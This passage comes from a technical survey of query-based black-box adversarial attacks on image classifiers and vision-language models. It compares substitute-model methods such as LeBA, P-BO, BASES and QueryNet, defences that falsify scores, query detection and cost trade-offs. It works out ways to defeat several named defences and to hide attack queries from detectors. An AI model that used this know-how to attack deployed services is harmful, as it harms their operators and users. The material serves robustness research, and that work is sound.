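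The correction may have contributed little to the untargeted results. P-BO begins each image with ten random queries, and its median query count was 11 on all three targets, so at least half of the attacks succeeded with the first query the attacker deliberately chose. A good transfer example might have fooled the target on many of these images with a single query, and trying one first would be an easy way to avoid the ten random queries.

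P-BO needed fewer queries with a mismatched substitute than with none. It took between 59 and 66 queries when an adversarially trained network was the substitute for ordinary CIFAR-10 targets.

The correction matters much more on ImageNet, where substitutes match the target less well. The next table shows the success rate within 1,000 queries and the failure-inclusive mean, calculated from the published success rates and means. In all four versions, the attacker searches over a coarser perturbation and enlarges it to full size. "Substitute only" means making one transfer example after another and ignoring the target's scores.

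| Version | Inception-V3 | MobileNet-V2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute only | 39.8%, 624 | 64.8%, 418 | 25.6%, 769 |
| Bayesian optimization, no substitute | 94.1%, 157 | 98.2%, 118 | 86.7%, 280 |
| P-BO, $\lambda$ fixed at 1 | 85.4%, 301 | 86.8%, 300 | 67.5%, 484 |
| P-BO, $\lambda$ adjusted | **94.4%, 132** | **98.8%, 105** | **88.2%, 249** |

Using the target's scores saves hundreds of queries compared with repeating transfer attacks. Adding the substitute to a search that already uses the scores saves only 11% to 16% of queries, and only with an adjusted coefficient. Giving the substitute full weight nearly doubles the number of queries on Inception-V3.

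These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of the correction the way comparing SimBA++ with LeBA isolates the effect of updating. In P-BO, the attacker uses the corrected predictions to choose every query, so removing the correction also removes the search, which makes the "substitute only" version a weak baseline. P-RGF, which also responds to the target's scores, is a stronger one. On Inception-V3, it succeeded on 80.1% of images, averaging about 354 queries per image with failures included. P-BO needed far fewer queries, but it also uses a different search method, and Bayesian optimization beat P-RGF even without a substitute.

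Cheng, Miao and colleagues also attacked vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. They used 120 captioned photographs, with MiniGPT-4 as the substitute, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16/255. They tried to make the target omit the main object from its caption. Their loss was the likelihood of the word for that object, but a service that returns only captions may not provide that likelihood.

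| Target | Success, no substitute | Success, P-BO | Mean over successes, no substitute | Mean over successes, P-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 68.3% | 95.8% | 96 | 13 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 79.2% | 90.8% | 58 | 27 |
| VPGTrans | 45.8% | 96.7% | 84 | 24 |

The median attack took between 11 and 16 queries, so MiniGPT-4 must have been a good substitute for all three targets. Adjusting the coefficient didn't change the success rate on InstructBLIP, but it raised the rate on mPLUG-Owl from 83.3% to 90.8%. The mean number of queries there rose from 24 to 27 for successful attacks, but fell from about 187 to 117 when failed attacks were included.

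### What carries over to the next image

For each new image, an attacker using P-BO discards the earlier answers, draws ten new random queries and resets $\lambda$ to 1. An attacker with a single image therefore gets the full benefit, and a bad correction on one image cannot harm the next. However, the queries spent on earlier images don't make later ones easier to attack.

Keeping the old answers would probably not help much. The Gaussian process measures similarity by distance between pixel values, and two different photographs are so far apart that an error on one would barely change the prediction for the other. In the example above, positions five apart have a similarity of $2^{-25}$, or about one in 33 million. The coefficient $\lambda$ would be easier to reuse because it describes how well the two networks match in general. An attacker could start each new image with the average $\lambda$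 from earlier images, though Cheng, Miao and colleagues do not report trying this.

A correction made by updating the substitute's weights can also apply to quite different photographs, as LeBA's tests on new images showed. MCG also keeps its updated layers, but Yin and colleagues report only averages, so it is unclear whether later images took fewer queries than earlier ones. Updates that make the substitute worse also carry over to later images, as happened with the hybrid batch attack on CIFAR-10.

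*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) trains a small new substitute for each image instead of keeping the weights of an earlier one. The attacker draws 10,000 photographs from a separate collection, picks the 299 closest to the image being attacked, and queries the target with these and the image itself. After training the substitute on the answers, the attacker makes an adversarial example on it and tries the example on the target. If the example fails, the attacker adds it to the training set with the target's answer, narrows the search and trains again. To narrow the search, the attacker multiplies the largest pixel difference between the last two failed examples by a contraction factor, and the next example has to stay within that distance of the latest failure. For example, a difference of 0.04 and a factor of 0.5 give a limit of 0.02.

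Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this succeeds within a fixed number of rounds if, among other assumptions, the substitute reproduces every stored answer with some confidence and the attack on the substitute keeps finding examples as the region shrinks. On ImageNet, they report better results than earlier attacks, including against vision transformers. However, the starting set takes 300 queries per image before the first attempt, so 1,000 images would take 300,000. An attacker could reuse answers across images, though not the substitute's weights, by drawing every starting set from the same 10,000 photographs and storing the answers. The total would then be at most 11,000 queries, including the seeds.

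Adapters could make it easier to keep or drop a correction. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen network. In LoRA, a common form, the attacker adds the product of two narrow matrices to a layer's weights and trains only those matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but an adapter of width 8 has only 16,000. *StolenLoRA* (2025) trains a substitute's adapter on a target's answers and chooses queries where the substitute is uncertain. Its goal is to copy the target's adapter, so it does not show whether the same training would produce better adversarial examples. An attacker who tried it could remove the adapter as soon as transfer got worse to restore the original substitute.

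P-BO could also run on a substitute that the attacker tunes between images. The weights would then capture what the images have in common, and the Gaussian process would correct the remaining error for each image. The coefficient $\lambda$ would also give a rough check on the tuning without extra queries, since it should rise if the substitute's loss is becoming more like the target's.

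## Does refinement survive defences and weaker feedback?

In 2020 tests against three defended networks, updating the substitute cut the average number of queries by about 16%, nearly as much as the 17.6% reduction on the same network without a defence. But those defences are weak by current standards, and several newer ones falsify the scores that an attacker would train on.

### Three defended networks from 2020

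Yang and colleagues ran SimBA++ and LeBA on three protected versions of Inception-V3. The first compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which removes some of the fine detail that an attacker adds. The second uses a denoiser, a separate network meant to remove adversarial changes. The third was trained with adversarial examples. The table also includes Square Attack, which uses no substitute.

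| Defence | Mean over successes, SimBA++ | Mean over successes, LeBA | Failure-inclusive mean, SimBA++ | Failure-inclusive mean, LeBA | Failure-inclusive mean, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 325.1 | 273.0 | 499.2 | 389.7 | 458.2 |
| Denoiser | 407.9 | 343.6 | 551.8 | 459.5 | 565.5 |
| Adversarial training | 422.9 | 355.0 | 547.4 | 461.1 | 531.8 |

In all three cases, each of the three LeBA runs took fewer queries than any SimBA++ run. Square Attack did better than SimBA++, which keeps its substitute fixed, on two of the three networks, but LeBA, which updates the substitute, did better than Square Attack on all three.

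But these defences hardly stopped ordinary transfer examples. TIMI alone fooled the adversarially trained network on 39.2% of images, compared with 49.0% for the undefended one. The substitute was therefore already a fairly good match, and LeBA only had to improve it.

### Stronger robust models

*RobustBlack* reports a much harder test, in which each pixel value could change by at most 4/255. Yang's L2 limit allows about twice that if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Two of the attacks, BASES and TREMBA, combine substitutes with queries, but neither retrains a substitute on the target's answers. BASES attacks a group of substitutes at once and uses the target's answers to set each one's weight. TREMBA trains a generator on substitutes, then uses queries to search among the perturbations the generator can produce.

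On an ordinary ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images and TREMBA on 89.6%. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020, they succeeded on only 2.8% and 3.6%, and four times as many queries did not close the gap. On Swin-L, a much larger robust transformer, both succeeded on about 1.3%. Square Attack, which uses no substitute, did better, succeeding on 16.1% of images on the robust ResNet-50 and 8.7% on Swin-L.

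These attacks failed even though adversarial examples existed. AutoAttack, which has full access to the target's weights, succeeded on 26.0% of images on Swin-L. The substitutes were the wrong kind of network. All ten in BASES's original group had ordinary training, so reweighting them could not have given it robust substitutes. When the attackers switched to robust ones, BASES's success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, overtaking Square Attack.

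Against a robust target, starting with a robust substitute looks safer than relying on updates to an ordinary one. *RobustBlack* does not test LeBA, but when the hybrid batch attack was run on robust CIFAR-10 models, tuning the substitutes barely changed the transfer rate. Gradient matching might do better, but a robust target's scores should change less with each small step, so the attacker has less to learn from.

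### Defences that alter the scores

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A defender can instead leave the classifier alone and change the scores it returns. Three defences published in 2026 do this without changing the predicted label.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, change the target's logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. For every query, the defence draws a new random number $m$ and multiplies all the logits by it. If the true probabilities of two classes are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the returned ones satisfy

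$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

Suppose the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, a ratio of 2. With $m = 0.5$ the returned ratio is 1.4, and with $m = 5$ it is 32. The order of the classes never changes, but an attacker who sees the top score fall cannot tell whether the image improved or $m$ decreased.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, alter the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If a margin lies a distance $r$ above the start $b$ of its interval, the defence returns one of two values:

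$$b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \quad \text{or} \quad b + h\tau - h\,r.$$

The choice depends on which of many narrow bands $r$ falls in, so a tiny change to the image can switch the choice. With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, three neighbouring margins give the following results.

| True margin | Returned margin |
|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 2.82 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.69 |

The attacker wants the margin to reach zero. The second image appears much better, so a search accepts it. The third image is better still but appears far worse, so the search rejects it and gets stuck.

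For each query, the gradient confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues calculates the true gradient of the attacker's loss, then looks for a set of probabilities that stays close to the true probabilities but makes the gradient appear to point in a different direction. The defence needs access to the target's weights and adds about 15% to the time per query.

All three defences greatly reduced the success of Square Attack on ImageNet, with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value.

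| Defence | Target | Query limit | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random logit scaling, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.6% |
| Dashed line | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% |
| Gradient confusion | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% |

The query limits and targets differ too much to rank the defences from these figures. Attackers also do better when they adapt to the defence. Against the dashed line defence, a search that sometimes accepts apparently worse images succeeded 39.1% of the time. Averaging ten answers to each query raised success against random logit scaling from 40.5% to 55.5% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, an older defence of this kind, was much less effective. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success against it from 45.8% to 81.4% just by reversing the search direction whenever the search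 stalled.

### What false scores would do to a substitute

None of the three papers tests an attack that trains a substitute, so we have to infer the effect from how each defence works.

Suppose a target with two classes uses random logit scaling. As in the earlier example, a step lowers the probability of the true class from 0.80 to 0.78, a log change of −0.025. If the defence draws $m = 2$ for the first query and $m = 5$ for the second, the target returns probabilities of 0.941 and 0.998. The log change becomes +0.059, so the attacker would train the substitute in the wrong direction. LeBA's scale factor $\gamma$ can't correct this, because it allows only for a constant difference in scale, and $m$ changes with every query.

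These errors are random, so they should average out eventually. But when $m$ varies between 0.5 and 10, the average log change in this example is about −0.005, while the typical random error is about 0.11. The attacker would have to repeat the pair of queries about 400 times just to make the error as small as the signal, and a LeBA update uses 24 pairs.

An attacker who receives scores for three or more classes could avoid most of this by changing the training loss. Multiplying every logit by $m$ multiplies the gaps between them by $m$ too, so the ratio of any two gaps stays the same. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 have a gap of 2 between the first two classes and 4 between the first and last. Doubling the logits gives gaps of 4 and 8, and the ratio is still one half. A substitute could learn to match these ratios from single queries, unless the scaling is so extreme that the returned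 probabilities round to 0 and 1. An ordinary search could use the ratios too. Dashtbani and colleagues report an adaptive attack against their own defence, but it only averages repeated answers.

The dashed line defence would be especially bad for LeBA as it stands. Fu and colleagues change only the highest score, which normally belongs to the true class until an attack succeeds. LeBA trains only on the true class's score. In the example above, a true fall of 0.18 in the margin appears as a fall of 2.95, and a further fall of 0.12 appears as a rise of 2.74. Squaring the errors would let such jumps dominate training. The other classes' scores keep their true relation to one another, so a loss that compares only those classes would still have good data.

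An attacker who knew $h$ and $\tau$ could recover the true margin from the returned one, although Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot tell which of the two formulas produced it. By their own definitions, the formulas give values in separate ranges, with the first giving at least $b + h\tau$ and the second at most that. The returned margin of 0.954 (0.95 in the table), for example, is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.954)/0.3 = 2.82. An attacker who didn't know the settings would have to estimate them, perhaps by querying a series of slightly different images and plotting the results. None of the four search tactics that Fu and colleagues tested does this.

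Gradient confusion returns the same scores each time for the same image, so averaging repeated queries does not help, and a substitute trained on these scores would learn the false gradient. The harm depends on the angle between the false gradient and the true one. On ten ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured many angles near 50°, a cosine of 0.64. Substitutes usually start with a cosine close to zero, so one that learned this false gradient perfectly would become better aligned with the true gradient.

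By Javeri's theory, an angle of 50° would make a search misjudge about 28% of small steps, which hardly seems enough to stop two thirds of attacks. Actual score differences are probably less reliable than the angles suggest. One possible reason is that the defence recalculates its changes for every image, so part of the difference between two answers comes from the defence rather than the target.

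False scores could also do more lasting damage to a substitute than to a search. A search that accepts a bad step can recover on the same image and starts over on the next, whereas a bad update to the substitute carries over to later images. With a fixed substitute, the attacker makes transfer examples without using the target's scores, and can still see which ones work because these defences preserve the label. We therefore expect score-altering defences to hurt LeBA's updates more than the transfer attacks it shares with SimBA++.

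### When the target returns only a label

LeBA could train its substitute model with a service that returns only the top class and its score, because both of its losses use only the probability of the true class. The attacker would have to judge progress by that score alone, as SimBA does.

The backward loss gets almost no usable information when the target returns only labels. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, describe label-only feedback as a step function that is 1 if the image fools the target and −1 otherwise. Almost every small step leaves the label unchanged. If an attacker treated the label as a probability of 1, each of these steps would give a log change of zero, and training on them would flatten the substitute's gradient. A step that changed the label would give the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. An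 attacker could learn at most the sign of the slope from such a step, and only near a class boundary.

With only labels, the attacker can still use a weaker form of the forward loss by training the substitute to predict the target's labels, as Papernot's attack did. But the results of Shi and colleagues showed that a label gives much less information per query than a set of scores.

Park and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the substitute fixed and using its gradient to guide a label-only search. Their attack, SQBA, works as follows:

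1. Use the substitute's gradient to make a large change that fools the target.
2. Move the result back towards the seed until it is only just on the wrong side of the target's class boundary.
3. Calculate the substitute's gradient at several points between the seed and an adversarial example made on the substitute. Choose the gradient that brings the current image closest to the seed while still fooling the target.
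4. Take the step, return to the boundary and repeat.
5. When the substitute's gradients stop helping, switch to random directions and estimate the gradient from the labels they produce.

The intermediate points matter because the gradient at the seed is nearly parallel to the original perturbation. Park and colleagues found that about a fifth of the way along the perturbation, the gradient was already nearly perpendicular to it. A perpendicular gradient is more useful to an attacker who is already at the boundary and wants to move along it towards the seed.

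With a ResNet-18 as the substitute, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of images against a VGG-16 within 100 queries, compared with 11.4% for the best of the other methods. At 1,000 queries, the figures were 80.9% and 40.8%. An attack counted as successful if the L2 norm of the change was at most 10% of the image's.

SQBA's advantage nearly vanished on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 22.5% of images, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump, a label-only search with no substitute. Ordinary substitutes again seem to be of little use against a robust target, even when the attacker doesn't rely on transfer alone.

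Label-only attacks also bypass defences that alter scores. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that their defences do nothing to stop these attacks, because the defences leave the labels unchanged.

### Detecting repeated queries

A service can also look for attacks in its record of past queries. It might store a compact summary of each image an account sends, compare every new image with the stored ones, and flag the account if too many are nearly identical. Fu and colleagues point out that such detection limits how many queries an attacker can make and makes efficient use of queries more important than speed.

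By-product data are easy to spot this way. With an L2 limit of 16.37, every image that LeBA queries is within that distance of the seed, so no two are more than 32.74 apart. Two unrelated photographs are usually much further apart. If they are colour images 299 pixels square and their pixel values differ by 0.3 on average, the distance is at least 0.3 × 518, or about 155. A detector could therefore separate the two cases with a simple distance threshold, and an average LeBA attack on Inception-V3 would give it about 300 near-copies of one photograph.

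Queries made only for training can be much less conspicuous. Shi and colleagues, for example, sent each generated picture only once. Papernot's procedure falls in between, since each round adds altered copies of images the attacker has already sent. Li's rule for choosing images that are far apart would help hide the attack as well as improve the training data.

A strict detector could also prevent LeBA's updates. An attacker who can send only 20 similar images would never collect the 24 pairs that an update needs. Carrying the stored pairs over to the next image would solve this and make the training data more varied.

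Alternating between seeds, as QueryNet does, might hide the similar queries from a service that checks only an account's most recent images, but not from one that searches the account's whole history. Defences that randomise scores make detection even easier, because the attacker has to send the same image repeatedly to average out the noise. Dashtbani and colleagues count this as a further advantage of their method.

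## When does the training repay its queries and computing time?

If the attacker trains the substitute only on queries they would have sent anyway, any improvement reduces the total number of queries from the start. If they first send queries just to train it, they may have to attack thousands of images before the training saves as many queries as it used, about 7,300 for LeBA on Inception-V3. The attacker could instead put the same effort into longer transfer attacks or more published networks, which can save a similar number of queries or more without training on the target's answers.

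### A break-even rule

Suppose training takes $E$ queries that the attacker would not otherwise have sent, and then saves $s$ queries on each later image. The training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{E}{s}$$

images. Both figures should come from failure-inclusive means.

Yang and colleagues trained LeBA's substitute while attacking 1,000 images, then froze it and attacked 1,000 new ones. On Inception-V3, the first run took 302.3 queries per image, or 302,300 in total. On the new images, the learned weights lowered the mean, counting failed attacks, from 212.5 to 171.0 queries per image, a saving of 41.5. If the first run served only to train the substitute, the queries saved would equal those used in training after 302,300 / 41.5, or about 7,300, new images.

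The attacker has no extra queries to recover if they wanted those 1,000 examples anyway. With a fixed substitute, each example would have taken 373.3 queries, so the attacker saves 71 queries per image even during training, and the saving continues on later images.

If an attacker wants only 500 of the 1,000 examples, getting them with a fixed substitute would have taken about 186,650 queries. Training on all 1,000 takes 115,650 more, which the attacker recovers after about 2,800 new images. If the attacker wants at least 81% of the examples, the training has already made up for its extra queries by the end of the first run.

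The table applies the rule to all five targets, assuming that the first 1,000 images were only for practice.

| Target | Queries for practice | Saved per new image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 302,300 | 41.5 | 7,300 |
| Inception-V4 | 472,900 | 38.7 | 12,200 |
| ResNet-50 | 188,500 | 13.2 | 14,300 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 836,700 | 34.2 | 24,500 |
| VGG-16 | 155,400 | 2.4 | 64,800 |

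These figures are rough. On Inception-V3, the success rate on new images rose from 99.7% to 99.8%, a difference of one image in 1,000. That one image accounts for up to 10 of the 41.5 queries saved, and without it the break-even point could be as high as 9,600 images. On VGG-16, the saving is so small that it could be due to chance.

The best length for the practice run is unknown, but a shorter one might break even sooner, since LeBA's benefit seems to appear fairly early. For example, if 100 practice images gave half the full saving, the attacker would break even after about 1,500 new images.

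If tuning makes the substitute worse, $s$ is negative and the training never makes up for its queries and computing time, however many images follow. This happened with by-product tuning on the ordinary CIFAR-10 target, even though collecting the training data took no extra queries.

An attacker can also calculate an upper limit on $s$ before training. Every attack takes at least one query, so if attacks average $m$ queries without the training, it can save at most $m - 1$ queries per attack. An attacker who needs only a few successes and starts with the easiest seeds has little to gain from training.

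It is harder to tell during an attack whether the training is worthwhile. If three images in 1,000 reach the 10,000-query limit, those failures alone give the query counts a standard deviation of about 535. If the attacker used the tuned substitute on 1,000 images and the fixed one on another 1,000, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of at least 24 queries, so the attacker could easily miss a true saving of 41.5. Yang and colleagues avoided some of this noise by attacking the same images with both substitutes, but a real attacker would not want to attack every image twice.

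### A test that left out the training queries

Lord and colleagues tested LeBA independently on 2,000 ImageNet images per target, after training it on 1,000 others. They compared it with its fixed-substitute version, SimBA++, and with their own attack, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"). GFCS follows the gradient of a fixed substitute. When that fails, it follows gradients of random mixtures of the substitute's class scores. This fallback searches at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, instead of the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception-v3 image. All three attacks used a ResNet-152 substitute and were limited to 10,000 queries.

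| Attack | VGG-16, median | VGG-16, success | Inception-v3, median | Inception-v3, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA++ | 30 | 100% | 59 | 99.40% |
| LeBA, already trained | 8 | 100% | 27 | 99.45% |
| GFCS | 6 | 99.90% | 18 | 98.60% |

LeBA's code crashed on ResNet-50 before it had processed all the images. Training could have saved few queries on that model, since the median was 5 queries for SimBA++ and 4 for GFCS.

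Training reduced the median much more here than it reduced the mean in Yang's test. Lord and colleagues had changed LeBA's code, replacing its unusual image preprocessing and resizing images to suit the substitute, which may explain part of the difference. But the median can also change a lot when only a few images become easier to attack. Suppose the first transfer example fools the target on 46% of images, and the second, after about 30 queries, brings the total to 54%. The median is then about 30. If training raises the first figure from 46% to 51%, the median drops to 2.

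Medians also obscure how many queries failed attacks use. On Inception-v3, GFCS failed on 1.40% of images and LeBA on 0.55%. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, these failures add 140 queries per image to GFCS's average and 55 to LeBA's. LeBA could therefore have a lower mean than GFCS when failures are included, even though its median is higher. Lord and colleagues chose not to report means because a few very long attacks dominate them. They expect a different fallback method would reduce GFCS's failures.

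These results exclude the queries used to train LeBA. If training took as many queries as in Yang's test, it would add about 78 queries per image on VGG-16 and 151 on Inception-v3, averaged over the 2,000 test images. On Inception-v3, this is more than the 85 queries per image that LeBA saves by failing less often than GFCS.

Chen and colleagues, who developed QueryNet, defend leaving out such queries. They argue that the average number of queries per image matters more than the total because it determines how many near-copies of each photograph a service receives. This argument applies better to QueryNet than to LeBA, whose practice run on Inception-V3 sends about 300 near-copies of each photograph.

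Using more substitutes improved GFCS without any training. When Lord and colleagues replaced the ResNet-152 with four other networks, the median number of queries on Inception-v3 fell from 18 to 9 and the success rate rose to 99.40%. LeBA can't use several substitutes in this way because it is designed for only one.

### Better settings

Yang and colleagues also varied two settings of LeBA's transfer attack, how many steps it takes and how often it runs. The table gives means on Inception-V3 that include failed attacks.

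| Steps per transfer attack | Every 10 rounds | Every 20 rounds | Every 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 342.1 | 363.1 | 348.5 |
| 10 | 283.8 | 302.3 | 311.4 |
| 15 | 263.2 | 261.7 | 278.9 |

Taking 15 steps every 20 rounds instead of the standard 10 lowers the mean from 302.3 queries to 261.7. This drop of 40.6 queries is more than half of the 71 that updating the substitute saves. It is also much larger than the spread between the three standard runs, which averaged between 301.2 and 304.1. Yang and colleagues note that they did not tune these settings heavily.

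The longer transfer attack might also help SimBA++, but the paper reports this test only for LeBA. If it does, updating the substitute model could save fewer queries when compared with a better-tuned SimBA++.

Other attacks are just as sensitive to their settings. When Lord and colleagues ran P-RGF, an older steered search, with the default settings of a newer one, its median query count fell from 128 to 48 on VGG-16 and from 282 to 90 on Inception-v3. Its success rate dropped by at most 0.25 percentage points.

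An attacker can tune an attack's settings without querying the target by using one of their own networks as a stand-in and attacking it with another. This takes only computing time, though the best settings may differ somewhat for the real target. LeBA's updates, by contrast, require the real target's outputs.

### Changing the mixture instead of the networks

BASES, the attack by Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, uses up to 20 published networks and changes only how much each one counts. For an image $x'$, the attacker minimises

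$$L(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i L_i(x'), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i = 1,$$

where $L_i$ measures how far the image is from fooling network $i$ and $w_i$ is that network's weight in the mixture. The attack runs as follows:

1. Give every network a weight of 0.05, take ten gradient steps on the combined loss, and query the target with the result.
2. If it fails, choose one network. Make one new image with its weight raised by 0.005 and another with its weight lowered by 0.005, rescaling the weights so that they still add up to 1.
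3. Query both images and keep the version that brings the target closer to the wanted answer.
4. Repeat with the next network, until the attack succeeds or reaches 50 queries.

In targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, with each pixel value changed by at most 16/255, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19 and averaged 3.0 queries when it succeeded. Against DenseNet-121, it succeeded on 99.4% and averaged 1.8. GFCS used the same 20 networks and was allowed up to 500 queries. It succeeded on 89.1% of images against VGG-19, averaging 101 queries, and on 95.2% against DenseNet-121, averaging 76.

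Cai and colleagues also tried a version of the hybrid attack with fixed substitutes. It used the same first image and ran Square Attack if that image failed. On DenseNet-121, the first image worked 75.5% of the time. Square Attack succeeded on only about a third of the rest within 500 queries, bringing the total success rate to 83.8%.

BASES's success rate against VGG-19 rose from 54% after the first query to 96% after 50, but the changing weights may not be the main reason. Fifty queries allow only 24 weight changes, so most networks' weights change once, by about a tenth. Cai and colleagues found that BASES performed similarly when they varied the size of these changes from 0.001 to 0.02. Each new image builds on the previous one, so gradient steps accumulate and could explain much of the improvement. Continuing the attack with equal weights would separate the two effects.

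Retraining could save BASES almost no queries in these tests. Its untargeted attacks averaged 1.2 queries, and each success needs at least one, so retraining could save at most 0.2 queries per success on average. Even if training took only 1,000 extra queries, it would need at least 5,000 successes to save as many queries as it used.

Cai and colleagues say the fine-tuning in the hybrid batch attack and LeBA gives "very slight improvements". This is a fair description of LeBA's 5% saving on ResNet-50, but less so of the hybrid batch attack's saving of about a third on MNIST.

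BASES depends on having a varied collection of networks. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem for tasks other than image classification. BASES also did badly against robust ImageNet targets when all its substitutes had ordinary training. Updating substitutes with query feedback could be more useful to an attacker who has only one or two suitable networks.

### How much computing the updates need

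If a forward pass of one image counts as one unit of computation, a gradient with respect to the pixels takes about two units, and LeBA's training takes about six for each stored pair.

SimBA++ takes ten gradient steps (20 units) for every 28 or so queries. LeBA does the same but also trains on about 27 stored pairs in that time, which adds about 162 units. GFCS calculates one gradient for every one or two queries. BASES calculates 200 gradients for each query, ten steps on each of 20 networks.

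| Attack | Units per query, roughly |
|---|---|
| SimBA++ | 0.7 |
| GFCS | 1 to 2 |
| LeBA, while training | 6.5 |
| BASES, 20 networks | 400 |

On Inception-V3, SimBA++ thus takes about 270 units of computing per image and LeBA about 2,000. With LeBA, the attacker does about 1,700 more units to save 71 queries, or 24 units for each query saved.

Yang and colleagues give no running times, so any conversion to seconds is an estimate. Cai and colleagues report that BASES needs about 18 seconds to prepare one query with 20 networks on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At 200 gradients per query, that is 0.09 seconds per gradient, or 0.045 per unit. LeBA's extra 1,700 units would then take about 77 seconds per image. The true figure could be several times lower, because a graphics card can process the 24 stored pairs together. However, ResNet-152 is larger than most of the networks in BASES, which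 would raise the figure.

We can compare this with the $1.50 per thousand images that Guo and colleagues reported for Google's vision service in 2019. That price may have changed, and the results below would rise or fall with it.

| Target | Queries saved per image | Value of the queries | Extra computing time | Break-even price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 71.0 | 10.7 cents | 77 seconds | $5.00 an hour |
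| ResNet-50 | 8.6 | 1.3 cents | 49 seconds | $0.95 an hour |

Updating saves money if the attacker can run the graphics card for less than the price in the last column. On these estimates, updating is much easier to justify on Inception-V3 than on ResNet-50. Saving time is harder, because the updates make the whole attack faster only if each query takes more than about 1.1 seconds on Inception-V3 or nearly 6 seconds on ResNet-50.

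An attacker can avoid most of this computing by training the substitute for a while and then freezing it. LeBA then needs no more computing per query than SimBA++ but keeps the learned weights. In Yang's test on new images, the frozen substitute still saved 41.5 queries per image on Inception-V3, worth about 6 cents at the 2019 price.

### Published running times

QueryNet provides better evidence on time, because Chen and colleagues measured its computing time on NVIDIA V100 cards. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, attacking 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 3.9 hours of computing on one card, or 1.40 seconds per image. QueryNet used a mean of 210.0 queries per image, compared with 365.6 for Square Attack, a saving of about 1.56 million queries in total. At $1.50 per thousand, the saved queries would cost more than $2,300. This is strong evidence that training a substitute from scratch can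 be worth the computing time, though it does not measure the value of continued updates.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of substitutes that QueryNet trains. This test allowed larger changes, up to 16/255.

| Substitutes trained | Mean queries | Computing time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.85 | 0.8 hours |
| 3 | 14.61 | 2.3 hours |
| 5 | 13.29 | 8.9 hours |

Going from one substitute to three saves 22,400 queries and adds 1.5 hours of computing, a saving of about 15,000 queries per extra hour. Going from three to five saves only 2,000 queries per extra hour. If queries cost $1.50 per thousand, the extra computing saves money when it costs less than about $22 an hour in the first case and $3 in the second. Chen and colleagues used three substitutes in their other CIFAR-10 tests as a compromise.

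Training substitutes takes much more computing on ImageNet. For that reason, Chen and colleagues trained QueryNet's substitutes only once there, and Suya and colleagues had not tried it at all. With one round of training, QueryNet averaged 123.0 queries against Inception-V3, only slightly fewer than Square Attack's 132.1. When Chen and colleagues used three published networks instead of training new ones, the average fell to 74.7, a much larger reduction.

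Some attacks need a lot of computing before their first query. Chen and colleagues report that the Simulator attack, which trains a general substitute model for unknown targets, takes more than 72 hours to prepare on a graphics card. Attacks that involve no training can also be slow. In their tests, ZOO averaged 56.35 seconds per successful CIFAR-10 attack, about 40 times as long as QueryNet.

Running times from different papers are hard to compare, and even a single paper can be unclear about them. *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations* (2021) gives both 15.15 and 209.21 seconds as the average time per image for a version of P-RGF. Chen and colleagues say LeBA is much slower than QueryNet because it does not process images in parallel, but give no time for LeBA.

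The attacker can also tune the substitute further before the attack. Zheng and colleagues found that the best group of pure transfer attacks did this, which takes more computing but no queries to the target. $E$ is then zero in the break-even rule, so any reduction in queries is an immediate net saving, and the attacker only has to weigh it against the extra computing time.

QueryNet also includes a way to stop training when it no longer helps. For each method of making images, the attacker tracks how often the result brings the target closer to a mistake. When a random search improves images more often than the substitutes do, the attacker stops using the substitutes to make new images, though they can still help choose which image to query. Once plain Square Attack does best, the attacker stops training the substitutes. This check uses only answers from earlier queries. An attacker using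 LeBA could similarly record how often transfer examples succeed and freeze the substitute once that rate stops rising.
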